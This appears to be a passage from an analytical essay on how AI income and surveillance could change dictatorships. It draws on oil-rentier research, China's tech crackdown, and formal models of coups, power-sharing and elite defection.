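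Nordvik's likely explanation is that rulers with onshore oil build up a large military, which can then turn on them. If only the value of the oil mattered, offshore oil should tempt plotters just as much. Armed conflict shows a similar pattern. In *Oil Price Shocks and Conflict Escalation*, Andersen, Nordvik and Tesei (2021) studied 132 countries between 1962 and 2009 and found that windfalls worsened conflict where oil was onshore and eased it where oil was offshore. According to *Curving the Resource Curse* (2020), scholars increasingly agree that oil-rich autocrats often struggle with violent challengers but easily suppress other pressure for change.

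Rent seems to protect a ruler best when he does not need a large force to guard its source. An AI data centre is on land, but it occupies one site, whereas an oilfield may have hundreds of wells and long pipelines. Rebels who captured a data centre would also need engineers, electricity and customers to earn anything from it. In this respect AI income might resemble income from offshore oil, although nobody has the data to test the comparison.

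### The argument that AI could act like oil

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on the economics of advanced AI, argue that AI could free rulers from their people as oil revenue does, and more completely. The argument has four steps:

1. AI systems and robots come to do most work better or more cheaply than people.
2. Income then goes to whoever owns the machines, and the state gets its revenue from the owners.
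3. The ruler no longer needs citizens as taxpayers or workers, and eventually does not need them as soldiers or officials either.
4. Rulers stop providing the schools, courts and freedoms that they provided because they needed citizens.

A government that taxes wages gains when its people become more productive, so it has a reason to educate them, while one that lives on oil needs to invest only enough to move the oil to port. Some people reply that humans will always keep certain jobs because customers prefer human workers. Drago and Laine answer that parents may well want a human teacher, but a state that earns nothing from educated workers has no financial reason to fund the school.

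They also suggest that the curse is taking hold when taxes on AI companies supply a share of government revenue similar to oil's share in Norway (about 30 percent) or Saudi Arabia (75 percent). By comparison, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average government's revenue in 2022 among members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion as part of a broader argument that people could lose control of their institutions without a sudden AI takeover. States, including dictatorships, currently depend on citizens to pay taxes, serve in the security forces, and write and apply laws. The paper argues that authoritarian governments' investment in education in South Korea and Taiwan helped bring about democracy two generations later. A government that could use AI in place of human engineers might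 never create such an educated public.

The argument starts with a forecast that AI will greatly reduce the need for human workers. Kulveit and colleagues note that the share of American national income that goes to workers has stayed near 60 percent for over a century, through electrification and the spread of computers. They think AI is different because it can compete with people at almost every mental task, including the new jobs that displaced workers used to move into. AI already does a good deal of office work, but no dictatorship has yet managed without most of its workforce. Drago and Laine themselves expect people to keep some manual work until robots improve.

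Rents can end a ruler's dependence on taxpayers, but he still depends on the men who guard him. Oil states still need soldiers, which is why the location of the wells can matter so much. A ruler with AI income and a human army would, like an oil monarch, face the most danger from people close to him.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea are the best test of the fourth step. *The Intelligence Curse* takes the comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries earned slightly more than 8,000 dollars per person a year from natural resources, and each had a ruler who took power in the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where President Teodoro Obiang's small circle kept the money, they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of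 revolt, which led Oman's rulers to share the wealth.

Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and armed drones would remove the threat of unrest, so a future sultan would have no need to be generous. But if AI made a state extremely rich, food and medical care for the whole population might cost only a small part of its income, and even a slight risk of unrest could justify the expense. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) suggests that dictatorships that provide basic services, as the Gulf monarchies do, may be the most stable, because they would also have popular support.

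Rulers can share wealth without granting political rights, as Oman's did when they built clinics but kept power. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if people live mainly on the state's share of AI profits, they lose their economic power over the state, while the state gains economic power over them. So a future in which rulers share wealth but grant no rights fits the oil evidence at least as well as one in which they abandon the population.

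### Who would own the machines

The second step matters most for dictators, because rents strengthen a ruler only if he can collect them. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil did little to protect dictators when foreign companies kept the profits. A dictatorship that buys AI from abroad would be worse off than an oil state of the 1950s, which at least had the oil in its territory. For example, if employers replace call-centre workers with a foreign AI service, the government loses the tax on their wages and the profit goes to another country.

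A ruler could try to nationalise AI as governments nationalised oil in the 1970s. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, a security-policy publication, sanctions, closer economic ties and stronger investment law may prevent governments from repeating those nationalisations even with ordinary resources. Nationalising AI would be harder because a seized data centre's chips soon become outdated and the supplier can stop updating the software, whereas an oilfield keeps producing under a new owner.

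Rulers with their own AI companies are better placed. China has many such companies, and the Gulf monarchies have put oil money into data centres. But no autocracy is known to draw a large part of its budget from AI, and in the Gulf, money has so far mostly flowed from oil into AI.

Even domestic ownership does not guarantee rents, which exist only while something keeps competitors out. If several companies sell equally good systems, the price falls towards the cost of electricity and chips, and most of the benefit goes to the customers. AI could then transform an economy while producing little revenue that the treasury could collect directly. Von Knebel notes that people disagree about whether data and computing power are the "new oil". A ruler who wanted oil-like income might have to create a monopoly and choose which businessman receives it.

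### Private wealth and the state's data

Business owners hold money that a ruler does not control, and they have long been able to hide it, but digital records make this harder. In many countries, each sale now produces an electronic invoice that the tax office can see and that appears in both the buyer's and the seller's accounts. Software can compare these invoices with declared income, bank transfers, property registers and company ownership records.

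Machine learning is most useful for detecting disguised ownership. If six small firms have different owners on paper but use the same phone number and keep passing the same money around, they probably belong to one person. An inspector might need months to discover this about one suspect, while software can check every firm in the country and rank them by how suspicious they look.

In December 2021, the tax office in Hangzhou, China, ordered Huang Wei, a livestream saleswoman known as Viya, to pay 1.34 billion yuan, about 210 million dollars, in back taxes, late fees and fines. She had falsely reported personal income as the earnings of small businesses. The office said it found the case by analyzing tax data.

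Honest governments use the same methods against tax evasion, but in a dictatorship these methods also let the ruler choose whom to punish. If most rich people have broken some rule, a ruler with a file on each of them can ruin one and frighten the rest without using their files.

Seizing wealth can also reassure a ruler's own allies. *A Signaling Model of Autocratic Expropriation* describes a dictator whose allies cannot tell whether he will stay loyal to them or make a deal with the old economic elite. If he seizes the old elite's property, he can no longer turn to them for support, so his allies can trust him more. When seizure would harm him too much, even a loyal dictator avoids it, and his allies learn nothing. When it would harm him less, a loyal dictator goes ahead, which lets his allies tell him apart from a disloyal one.

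Better data should make it easier for a ruler to seize assets. But seizure signals his loyalty to his backers only if a disloyal ruler would be unwilling to do the same, so software that makes it easy for every ruler could make the signal less convincing. His backers may also realize that the tax office holds data on them too.

### How Beijing curbed its technology firms

China's campaign against its technology companies shows how far a strong party-state can go in controlling private companies. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised the country's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, was about to raise more than 34 billion dollars in what would have been the largest share sale in history. On 3 November, two days before trading was to begin, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing.

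In April 2021, the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for pressing merchants to sell only on its platform. The central bank ordered Ant to restructure, break up its monopoly on information and obtain a licence for its credit-scoring business. In January 2023, Ma agreed to give up control of Ant.

The ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York at the end of June 2021. Within days, China's internet regulator opened a security review and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. The company left the New York exchange a year later, and the regulator fined it about 8 billion yuan. In 2021 a state-backed investor also bought 1 percent of a subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and received a seat on the subsidiary's board.

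When the Chinese government acted against technology companies such as Ant and Didi, it gave reasons that a democracy might also give, including competition, financial risk and data protection, and some of the companies' practices were abusive. It did not need AI to act against them, because its power over licences, share listings and app stores was enough. The dispute was partly over data, since Ant and Didi held detailed records of people's spending and movements.

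No technology magnate organised open resistance. Ma had money, fame and hundreds of millions of customers, but he had no soldiers and no post in the party. Like other wealthy people outside the ruling coalition, he was easier to subdue than a general inside it.

The campaign also led investors to sell the companies' shares and made founders cautious. In the interview *Unpacking the Rise of 'Smart Authoritarianism' in China* (Hendrix, 2026), the political scientist Jennifer Lind argues that modern autocracies try to keep political control while limiting the economic damage of repression. Beijing's later conduct fits this description. In February 2025, Xi Jinping held a televised meeting with leading entrepreneurs, including Ma and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek.

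### Kaire's argument about an AI boom

José Kaire, a political scientist at Arizona State University, thinks the new technology elite could become an asset to Xi. He bases this view on his book, *The Road to Repression* (2025), which examines why many dictatorships became more repressive after opening their economies. Insiders feared that new business owners and opposition leaders would gain influence at their expense. Rulers who depended on strong insiders had to reassure them, and did so by cracking down on outsiders. Mexico's presidents, for example, repressed opposition groups they had long tolerated, to compensate party bosses for accepting economic reform. Kaire estimates that about half of all autocracies followed a similar path.

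AI creates new wealth, and *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (Kaire, 2026) argues that new wealth lets a leader bring in allies who owe their success to him, which makes the old elite less necessary. In China, one of Xi's closest allies heads the new Central Science and Technology Commission, which brings control of the sector closer to Xi's inner circle. The state promotes AI companies that follow his priorities and disciplines entrepreneurs who act more independently. If the sector produces people whose fortunes depend on Xi, he gains an alternative base of support and more freedom in dealing with party elders and other established figures.

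Kaire's argument implies that new wealth frightens strong insiders, so the ruler has to placate them, whereas a ruler who is already strong can use the wealth to weaken insiders further. If so, an AI boom would widen existing differences between regimes, helping a dominant leader like Xi more than one who still answers to his generals.

The evidence for a new loyal elite is thin so far, and Kaire says we do not yet know how far the process goes. He shows that Xi's allies supervise the sector, but not that AI founders have influenced an appointment, a purge or a succession. The founders' dependence on Xi also limits their usefulness to him. Someone who owes everything to the leader will rarely oppose him but may have little to offer in a confrontation with the army. For now, the founders help Xi mainly by supplying growth and technology that he can credit to his own leadership.

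### Busts, flight and rival power

Income that rises quickly can also fall quickly, and supporters who have grown used to it may turn on the ruler when it does. The Shah of Iran had enormous oil revenue in the 1970s but fell in 1979. Theda Skocpol, whom Smith and Waldner quote, explained that he had not ruled "through, or in alliance with, any independent social class". Despite his wealth, no organised group was ready to fight for him.

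In the developing countries that depended most on oil exports, protests became more common when prices slumped, but neither booms nor busts had a significant effect on how long regimes lasted. One reason, according to Andersen and Ross, is that most oil states use savings funds to smooth their spending and borrow heavily when prices fall.

A ruler who depended on AI income might find this harder. Drago and Laine regard AI as a more lasting source of income than oil because it cannot run out. But an AI company can lose its customers within months if a competitor releases a better model, and lenders may be less willing to accept ageing chips as security than oil reserves.

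Elites who fear seizure can also move their wealth abroad, which Von Knebel describes as a historical limit on what governments could take. An AI company is easier to move than an oil field because its staff and software can cross a border, although its data centres have to stay. Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and the American company Meta agreed to buy it that December. China's commerce ministry then said it would review the deal.

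When members of the elite leave the country, the ruler loses revenue and talent, though he may also lose a possible rival. Russia imprisoned the oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky in 2003 and transferred most of his company's assets to a state firm. His punishment led most other Russian magnates to stay out of politics. After his release ten years later, he financed opposition groups from abroad.

AI companies could also become powerful enough to bargain with the ruler. Drago and Laine expect the leading developers to collect rents from the whole economy and to gain economic power that only states used to have. A ruler could respond by nationalizing them, as governments did with oil. According to Andersen and Ross, many rulers used their national oil companies to control patronage and keep the transactions secret. A state AI company could serve the same purposes.

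Someone still has to run the state company, and that person controls the money that keeps everyone else loyal. In 2016, President José Eduardo dos Santos of Angola put his daughter Isabel in charge of the national oil company, Sonangol. His chosen successor, João Lourenço, dismissed her within two months of taking office in September 2017.

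## The bargain between ruler and elite

In July 2017, before João Lourenço took office, Angola's parliament passed a law barring the next president from replacing the heads of the army, the police and the intelligence service for eight years. Besides dismissing Isabel dos Santos, Lourenço replaced the police and intelligence chiefs that November and the army chief the following April.

No court enforces the deal between a dictator and his elite, because a court strong enough to do so could also restrain both sides, and neither wants that. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, report that about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established custom, and about a third involved open violence.

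### Allies who cannot trust one another

If the ruler breaks his word, the elite's only serious sanction is to remove him. Whether they dare to depends partly on what they expect to do to each other afterwards. Gehlbach and colleagues explain this with a model by Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin. Each member of the leadership has some power, and any group that is stronger than the rest can eliminate the others. The survivors share the spoils, but nothing stops them from turning on one another.

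Two people of unequal power can't share power for long in this model, because the stronger one eliminates the weaker. If there are four people with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the first three have a combined power of 12 and can remove the strongest. Those three are then safe with each other. Any two could eliminate the third, but the weaker of the two refuses because he would be the next victim. Acemoglu and his co-authors compare the removal of the strongest member with the fate of Lavrenty Beria, the Soviet security chief, whom his colleagues arrested a few months after Stalin's death in 1953.

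Stalin, while alive, can be represented as a fifth person with a power of 20. The other four have a combined power of 22 and could remove him, but the one with 10 won't join them because he knows that the other three would then remove him. So the tyrant survives because his subordinates distrust each other.

A small change can upset this balance. Suppose software can do the job of the person whose power is 3, so his power no longer counts. The remaining three have a combined power of 19 against the ruler's 20, so the ruler can eliminate them all, even though their own jobs have not been automated. Real power doesn't come in exact units, but the example suggests that senior figures have reason to worry when a minor colleague becomes replaceable.

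### How a ruler becomes too strong to remove

Dictators seldom gain this kind of advantage in one step. Svolik, in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, a 2009 article, models how it builds up. The same steps repeat for as long as the ruler stays in office:

1. The ruler decides whether to take some power that belongs to his allies, for example by moving a ministry's budget into his own office.
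2. The allies can't observe this decision directly. They see only signs of it, such as rumours or an unexpected transfer, and such signs also appear when he has done nothing wrong.
3. The allies decide whether to attempt a coup, which may fail.
4. If they do nothing, or if they fail, the ruler keeps what he took, and the next coup is less likely to succeed.

For example, suppose a general values being on the winning side of a coup at 10, being on the losing side at −10, and staying loyal at 4 as long as the ruler keeps his promises. If p is the coup's chance of success, joining is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. This is more than the value of staying loyal only if p is above 70 percent.

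Suppose a coup today has a 60 percent chance of success. The general stays loyal if the ruler keeps his word. If he discovers that the ruler is cheating, he expects nothing from loyalty and needs only a 50 percent chance, so he rebels. The ruler knows this, so he has a reason to behave. But if the ruler gets away with two secret grabs, each of which cuts a coup's chance of success by six percentage points, the chance falls to 48 percent. The general then does better to put up with the cheating, even if he knows about it.

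Svolik calls a dictatorship contested while the ruler's allies can still credibly threaten a coup, and established once they can't. This difference helps explain why some dictators fall within months and others last for decades. A ruler is most vulnerable early on, and each year he survives may make him safer. But part of this pattern could arise simply because weak rulers fall early, leaving those who were strong from the start.

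Allies in this model cannot avoid mistakes, and will sometimes rebel against a ruler who has kept his word and sometimes leave a real grab unpunished. Suppose that a ruler attempts a grab in one year out of five, and that alarming signs appear in 80 percent of the years with a grab and 20 percent of the years without one. In a hundred years there would be 16 true alarms and 16 false ones. Allies who rebelled at every alarm would be attacking an honest ruler half the time, while allies who waited for proof would let a ruler who had attempted a grab grow stronger.

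### Councils and parties

Allies make fewer mistakes when they have the same information as the ruler. According to *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik, 2009), this is why dictators set up councils, parties and legislatures that might restrain them. Between 1950 and 1990, 80 to 90 percent of dictatorships had at least one political party.

In their model, the ruler promises his allies a fixed share of the benefits of power. In a crisis there is nothing to share, but only the ruler knows whether there is a crisis. Allies who receive nothing can't tell whether he is short of money or lying. To keep him honest, they have to consider joining a challenger whenever the payments stop, so even an honest ruler may lose office in a crisis. If a council reviews the accounts, the allies no longer need to rebel every time he says he has nothing to share. Holding office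 is then worth more to him, so he has more to lose by cheating.

For example, suppose that crises come in four years out of ten and that the allies are due 40 percent of the benefits in a good year. The table uses Boix and Svolik's formulas to calculate the minimum value the ruler must place on next year's benefits, relative to this year's, for honesty to be in the ruler's interest.

| Chance that a rebellion succeeds | Without a council | With a council |
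|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 25% | 0.89 | 0.82 |

A ruler who values next year at 75 percent of this year keeps his promise only if he has both strong allies and a council. The council also protects him. In the top row, an honest ruler without a council has a 20 percent chance of losing office each year, because a crisis comes in 40 percent of years and half of the resulting rebellions succeed.

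A rebellion is less likely to succeed when the ruler personally holds more power. Suppose governing requires 60 percent of the power in the country. The ruler holds 20 percent, his allies hold 40, and the people he excludes hold the other 40. A challenger who unites the excluded still needs 20 more, so he has to win over half of the allies. If the ruler's own share rises to 30 percent, he needs allies with only 30, and the challenger has to win over two-thirds of them. If the ruler holds 40 percent, the challenger needs all of the allies, and if the ruler holds more than that, nobody can govern without him.

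In Boix and Svolik's account, Stalin passed this point during the purges of 1936 to 1938. The formal rules of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, hardly changed. But Stalin now chose who attended, set the agenda and often called meetings late at night, with no record of what they decided. Between 1950 and 1952, when poor health often kept him away from Moscow, his colleagues met without him about 40 times a year. They set up committees, agendas and clear membership rules, and built on these after his death.

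Mexico is an example of a lasting bargain. It had more than 50 presidents in its first four decades of independence. Plutarco Elías Calles founded a national ruling party in 1929, when no general was strong enough to seize power easily. About a quarter of the army revolted and lost. Later presidents had great power, including over who succeeded them, but they left office after six years.

Boix and Svolik also compared dictatorships across the world from 1950 to 1999. Leaders lasted 8.5 years on average with a legislature and 6.1 years without one. After allowing for other differences, such as income, they estimated that a legislature cut the risk of a coup to about an eighth of what it would otherwise be. Rulers who already feel secure may be more willing to tolerate a legislature, so the true effect is probably smaller.

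Creating a party also seems to protect dictators from coups. *How Autocrats Defend Themselves Against Armed Rivals* reports fewer coups and coup attempts against dictators who created a party while in office.

Sharing power carries a risk that the council model mostly leaves out. A general who receives a real command can use it to overthrow the ruler who gave it to him. Paine calls this the threat-enhancing effect of power-sharing. Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that regimes founded by rebels manage this risk unusually well. Rebel leaders have to trust their commanders during a long war, so by the time they take power, each side has good reason to believe the other's promises.

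### Measuring personalisation

Personalisation is the process by which a ruler takes power away from the rest of the ruling coalition, often without any change in the constitution. Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026), like Wright, treat it as a gradual change that can occur in many kinds of regime.

Geddes and colleagues also built a yearly index of personalism from eight indicators. Researchers read histories of each regime and record, for example, whether the ruler personally controls the security services, picks the party's executive committee, promotes officers for loyalty or has created an armed guard outside the regular army. A statistical model combines the answers into a score between 0 and 1.

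Other scholars use different indicators of personalism, and the choice could affect their findings. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) therefore compares six measures in a study of economic growth. Whenever dictatorships grew more slowly than democracies, the gap was concentrated in the personalist ones. The paper defines personalist rule as the concentration of power in an individual or a small elite. This definition is reasonable for a study of growth, but it doesn't separate a dictator who dominates his inner circle from one who answers to it.

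All these measures rely on visible events, such as a purge or the creation of a new presidential guard, so AI could make personalisation harder to detect. If only the president could search his ministers' messages and bank records, he would gain power over them without removing anyone from a post, and the score might not change for years.

The effect of personalisation on stability is also unclear, as Grundholm's *Taking It Personal?* points out. A ruler who has taken power from his allies has less to fear from them. But he has also dismantled the committees that might have handled a crisis or a succession, and the people he pushed out may still want to remove him.

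### Why insiders wait for each other

Members of an elite often watch a ruler gather power and do nothing, even when together they could stop him. Removing him would benefit all of them, but only the plotters would risk their lives, so each would rather leave it to the others. Economists call this free-riding.

In the earlier example, joining a coup with an 80 percent chance of success was worth 6 to a general. Suppose he can instead stand aside, which lowers the coup's chance of success to 75 percent. He gets 7 if it succeeds, because he too is rid of a dangerous ruler, and keeps his 4 if it fails. Standing aside is therefore worth 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 4 = 6.25, more than the 6 he expects from joining. If every general reasons this way, no coup takes place.

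Plotters can change this by threatening people who stay neutral. If bystanders receive nothing after a successful coup, standing aside is worth only 1, and joining is much better. Boix and Svolik make this assumption in their model, where allies who backed the losing ruler lose everything. The main obstacle is then that potential rebels lack confidence in each other, because each wants to join only if he expects enough others to join for the rebellion to succeed.

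Secrecy makes it hard to build this confidence. Each ally hears the challenger's offer privately and forms his own estimate of its value. Boix and Svolik calculate that he joins if his estimate is higher than ρ(r + b), where ρ is the share of allies that a rebellion needs, b is what the ruler pays him and r is the penalty for taking part in a failed rebellion. With half the allies needed, pay of 4 and a penalty of 10, he joins if he values the offer at more than 7. This threshold falls to 5 if the ruler stops paying, and rises to 12 if he keeps paying but doubles the penalty. Pay and punishment are therefore substitutes, and a ruler who can punish easily can pay his allies less.

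A dictator can also make it harder for his allies to act together. Timoneda (2020) argues that rulers in a crisis deliberately enlarge their coalitions because plotters find it hard to coordinate with newcomers. Sharing power with more people can therefore leave each of them with less control over the ruler. Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, similarly argues that elites who lack cohesion may have little influence even where power-sharing is widespread, whereas earlier work assumed that elites coordinate more easily as dictators share more power.

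### Who defects: evidence from Russia

Most plots stay secret, so it is hard to study which insiders are disloyal. Leaving a ruling party is a milder kind of defection that happens in public. *Elite Defection under Autocracy* (Reuter and Szakonyi, 2019) uses election records to study defections from United Russia, the party that supports Vladimir Putin.

They collected 117,834 candidacies in Russian regional elections from 1999 to 2016 and picked out those for United Russia. They kept the people who ran again in the same region within six years, since a second campaign forced those candidates to stay with the party or leave it. A research assistant searched for news about each apparent defector, and they dropped 21 people whom the party had probably expelled. Of the remaining 4,291 cases, 320 (7.5 percent) were defections.

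Candidates with their own sources of support, such as those who ran a private company or had once won a seat as independents, were more likely to defect. Reuter and Szakonyi put the likelihood of defection at about 12 percent for candidates who stood in a single district, where they had to win voters themselves, and 2.5 percent for those on a party list. Candidates who had won their last election or who worked for the government were more likely to stay.

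Defections were also more common in regions where firms connected to United Russia earned less from the connection, where the party gave the opposition more leadership posts in the legislature, and where appointments depended on personal ties to the governor. Reuter and Szakonyi conclude that insiders leave when they are unsure whether the regime will go on rewarding them. Giving posts to opponents may quieten the opposition, but it leaves fewer posts for loyal supporters.

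This supports the idea that personal rule makes the bargain less certain, though these politicians gave up a party label and were not plotting against Putin. The study also can't be used to determine whether people who left politics altogether were unhappy with the party. Del Río's *Strategic Uncertainty and Elite Defections in Electoral Autocracies* examines the question across many countries and lists other conditions that earlier research has linked to defection, such as economic downturns and more competitive elections.

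An AI system that ranked officials by their risk of defection would probably use the same kind of information that Reuter and Szakonyi used. A ruler with such a ranking could make candidates whose loyalty is in doubt more dependent on him by giving them party-list places, or he could keep them off the ballot. He might also drive out the people who are best at winning votes.

### Who can see whom

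Several governments already use software to monitor their own officials. The effect on the bargain between ruler and elite depends on whether the elite can also see more of what the ruler does.

Suppose only the ruler gains from AI. A plot needs people to approach one another, and each approach may give it away. If ten approaches each carry a 2 percent risk of discovery, the plot has an 82 percent chance of staying secret. If software that scans messages and tracks phones raises the risk to 10 percent per approach, that chance falls to 35 percent. If a coup succeeds three times out of four when it stays secret and fails when it is discovered, its overall chance of success falls from 61 percent to 26 percent.

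In the earlier example, the general needed a 50 percent chance of success before he would punish a cheating ruler. The ruler therefore had a reason to keep his promises when the chance was 61 percent, but not when it fell to 26 percent. Fewer coups take place, and personalisation speeds up because nobody can stop it. The regime would look calmer to an outside observer, at least while the ruler lived.

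Now suppose the allies also gain. A council might directly monitor treasury payments, appointments and troop orders, using software to flag anything unusual. Say an alarm now goes off in 95 percent of years with a grab and only 5 percent of years without one. With one grab every five years, a century would bring 19 true alarms and four false ones, instead of 16 of each. A ruler who knows his allies will probably catch him also has less reason to attempt a grab.

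In this second case, the allies must be able to trust what the system shows them. A ruler who controls the programmers could hide payments from the council or invent evidence against its members, so the allies would need their own technicians and access that he can't switch off. There is no public example of a dictatorship whose senior figures have this kind of access to the leader's dealings.

The two effects could also cancel out. In the council table, a ruler who faces strong allies and no council has to value the future at 0.80 or more to stay honest. If a new system gives the allies a perfect view of the accounts but halves their chance of removing him, the threshold is 0.82, so he would be about as likely to cheat them as before. The bargain becomes easier to keep only if the allies gain information without losing much of their ability to remove him.

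### The dangerous period before the system works

These comparisons assume the software is already running. While the ruler is building it, the elite still has troops and offices and can see that its position is about to get worse.

The same three values apply: 10 for a successful coup, −10 for a failed one and 4 for staying loyal. A plot with probability p of success has an expected value of 20p − 10, so plotting is better than loyalty only if p is above 70 percent, and few plots are that promising. Suppose insiders then hear about a system that would let the ruler identify and purge anyone he distrusts. If they expect loyalty to be worth −2 from then on, plotting is better whenever p is above 40 percent. Many plots that were too risky are now worth trying, even though a coup is no easier than before.

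If a purge is as bad for its victim as a failed coup, an insider would have to put his chance of being purged at about 43 percent for the value of loyalty to fall from 4 to −2. At 20 percent, loyalty would still be worth 1.2, and a plot would need a 56 percent chance of success to be equally attractive. The ruler could try to offset the fear of a purge with money, but at 43 percent he would have to raise the value of a safe post from 4 to about 14.5 to make loyalty as attractive as before.

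The danger passes once the system works well enough to expose plots. The table follows an imaginary ruler through the whole process.

| Stage | Chance that a coup succeeds | Value of loyalty | Chance needed | Does plotting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the project | 60% | 4 | 70% | No |
| Insiders learn of it | 55% | −2 | 40% | Yes |
| System partly working | 45% | −2 | 40% | Yes |
| System fully working | 20% | −2 | 40% | No |

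A coup of this kind depends on five conditions:

1. Insiders learn about the system before it works.
2. They expect the ruler to use it against them, and he can't convince them otherwise.
3. A coup still has a reasonable chance of success.
4. The insiders trust each other enough to act.
5. They expect to be better off under whoever replaces him.

The first condition is likely to hold for any large project. In most countries, the security officials whom the system could later expose would be the ones buying the equipment, connecting the databases and running the tests. But the ruler can present the system as a tool against crime or protest, and this may be his real purpose when he starts. He can also introduce it in stages, none alarming enough to justify the risk of a coup.

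The second depends on the ruler's reputation and on his means of reassuring people. He could give his senior allies control of part of the system, but he would lose some of the advantage he wanted. The third and fourth work against each other because, as the system grows, insiders become more certain of the threat but it becomes more dangerous for them to talk to each other. A shared danger may also reduce free-riding, since insiders who wait for others to act are no safer from the purge than those who do.

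The fifth is the easiest to overlook. If the coup succeeds, its leader inherits the system, and his fellow plotters may soon fear him as they feared his predecessor. If that lowers the value they place on a successful coup from 10 to 4, the chance of success they need rises from 40 to 57 percent. They could agree to dismantle the system, but no court would enforce that promise either.

The calculation also assumes that insiders weigh odds and payoffs. Song's *Trends in Political Science Research*, a review of work published between 2018 and 2025, describes a growing number of studies that explain elite behaviour by routine, accident and other causes that rational models leave out. Frightened people may also overestimate or underestimate their chances.

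### Coups that came before the purge

No known coup was caused by an AI system, but people have often removed a leader because they expected him to remove them. One of the clearest cases is the fall of Maximilien Robespierre, the dominant figure in France's revolutionary government. On 26 July 1794 he told the national assembly that it contained traitors but refused to name them, so many deputies could imagine that he meant them. They had him arrested the next day, and he was guillotined the day after. An AI system that might flag anyone would create a similar uncertainty.

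Idi Amin, Uganda's army commander, overthrew President Milton Obote in January 1971 while Obote was at a summit in Singapore. Amin had reason to believe that Obote was about to have him arrested over missing army funds. In Zimbabwe in November 2017, Robert Mugabe dismissed his vice-president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, who had close ties to the military. A week later the army chief, Constantino Chiwenga, publicly demanded an end to the purge of liberation war veterans from the ruling party. Soldiers took control of the capital within two days, and Mugabe resigned before the end of the month.

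Nikita Khrushchev faced two such attempts. In 1957 several senior colleagues tried to remove him because, as Boix and Svolik recount, they suspected that his attacks on Stalin's legacy and his increasing tendency to decide alone would end in their own elimination. The plot failed, and its leaders lost their posts but not their lives, which may have made the next plot less frightening. If the payoff from failure rises to −2, plotting against a ruler who keeps his promises becomes worthwhile at a 50 percent chance of success instead of 70.

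The second attempt, in October 1964, is closer to the case of AI. In 1961 Khrushchev had introduced a rule requiring part of every party committee to be replaced at each election. He then split the regional party organisations in two, which cut the authority of the regional bosses. These measures threatened officials in general, whether or not he distrusted them personally. His colleagues removed him and soon reversed both reforms. They had other complaints, including failed harvests and the Cuban missile crisis, so the reforms alone can't explain his fall.

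These cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because people who seize power often claim self-defence and historians often can't check whether a purge was really coming. Reliable records of plots that a ruler discovered in time are also rare. Some purges went ahead without anyone pre-empting them. Stalin had thousands of his officers arrested or shot in 1937 and 1938, and the army didn't move against him.

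Speed and surprise help explain some of these failures to resist. Saddam Hussein became president of Iraq on 16 July 1979. Six days later he called several hundred party leaders to a meeting, where the accused learned of their supposed treason by hearing their names read out. Guards led them from the hall one at a time, and Saddam made some of those who remained take part in the executions. He had spent years building up the security services under the previous president, so he could carry out the purge without creating a new system that might have warned its victims.

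## Watching officials

A ruler without Saddam's hold on the security services can still protect himself through his choice of officials. But an able candidate, who would serve him better, is also better placed to betray him. Political scientists call this the loyalty-competence trade-off.

### Why an able aide is dangerous

According to the political scientist Scott Gehlbach, the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin were the first to model this trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. *Dictators and their Viziers* (2011) uses "vizier", the title of a Muslim ruler's chief minister, for any powerful aide. In the model, plotters may try to win the vizier over, and he has to judge whether a plot will work. Able viziers are more dangerous only because they are better at judging when betrayal will benefit them. The model doesn't assume that they are greedier or less honest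 than others.

An aide with the payoffs from the earlier coup examples joins a plot only if he thinks its chance of success is above 70 percent. Suppose that 40 out of every 100 plots would succeed with his help. If he can't tell which ones, each looks to him like a 40 percent chance, so he stays loyal. Now suppose he can judge correctly nine times out of ten whether a plot would succeed. He will expect 42 of the 100 to succeed, and 36 of those would. A plot he expects to succeed therefore has an 86 percent chance of success, so he joins it.

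The table shows how accurate an aide's judgement can be before he becomes a danger to the ruler. An aide who tossed a coin would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Share of plots strong enough to succeed | Most accurate aide who stays loyal |
|---|---|
| 10% | Right about 95% of the time |
| 40% | Right about 78% of the time |
| 60% | Right about 61% of the time |

A secure ruler can hire almost anyone, but Egorov and Sonin expect weak and vulnerable rulers to choose mediocre subordinates, because a ruler in trouble needs aides whose judgement is little better than chance. Those subordinates may then govern so badly that the ruler becomes even weaker.

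Harsher punishment helps less than one might expect, because a ruler can punish a traitor only if the plot fails. In the example with 40 strong plots, the penalty for failure would have to be more than three times as bad (−32 instead of −10) to keep the able aide loyal. A ruler who already executes failed plotters may have no harsher penalty available.

Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, explains that dictators prefer incompetent subordinates because they have worse prospects elsewhere. A competent minister can hope for a post under the next ruler, so he has less reason to protect the current one. Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja are working on a newer model in which the aide can also try to replace the ruler.

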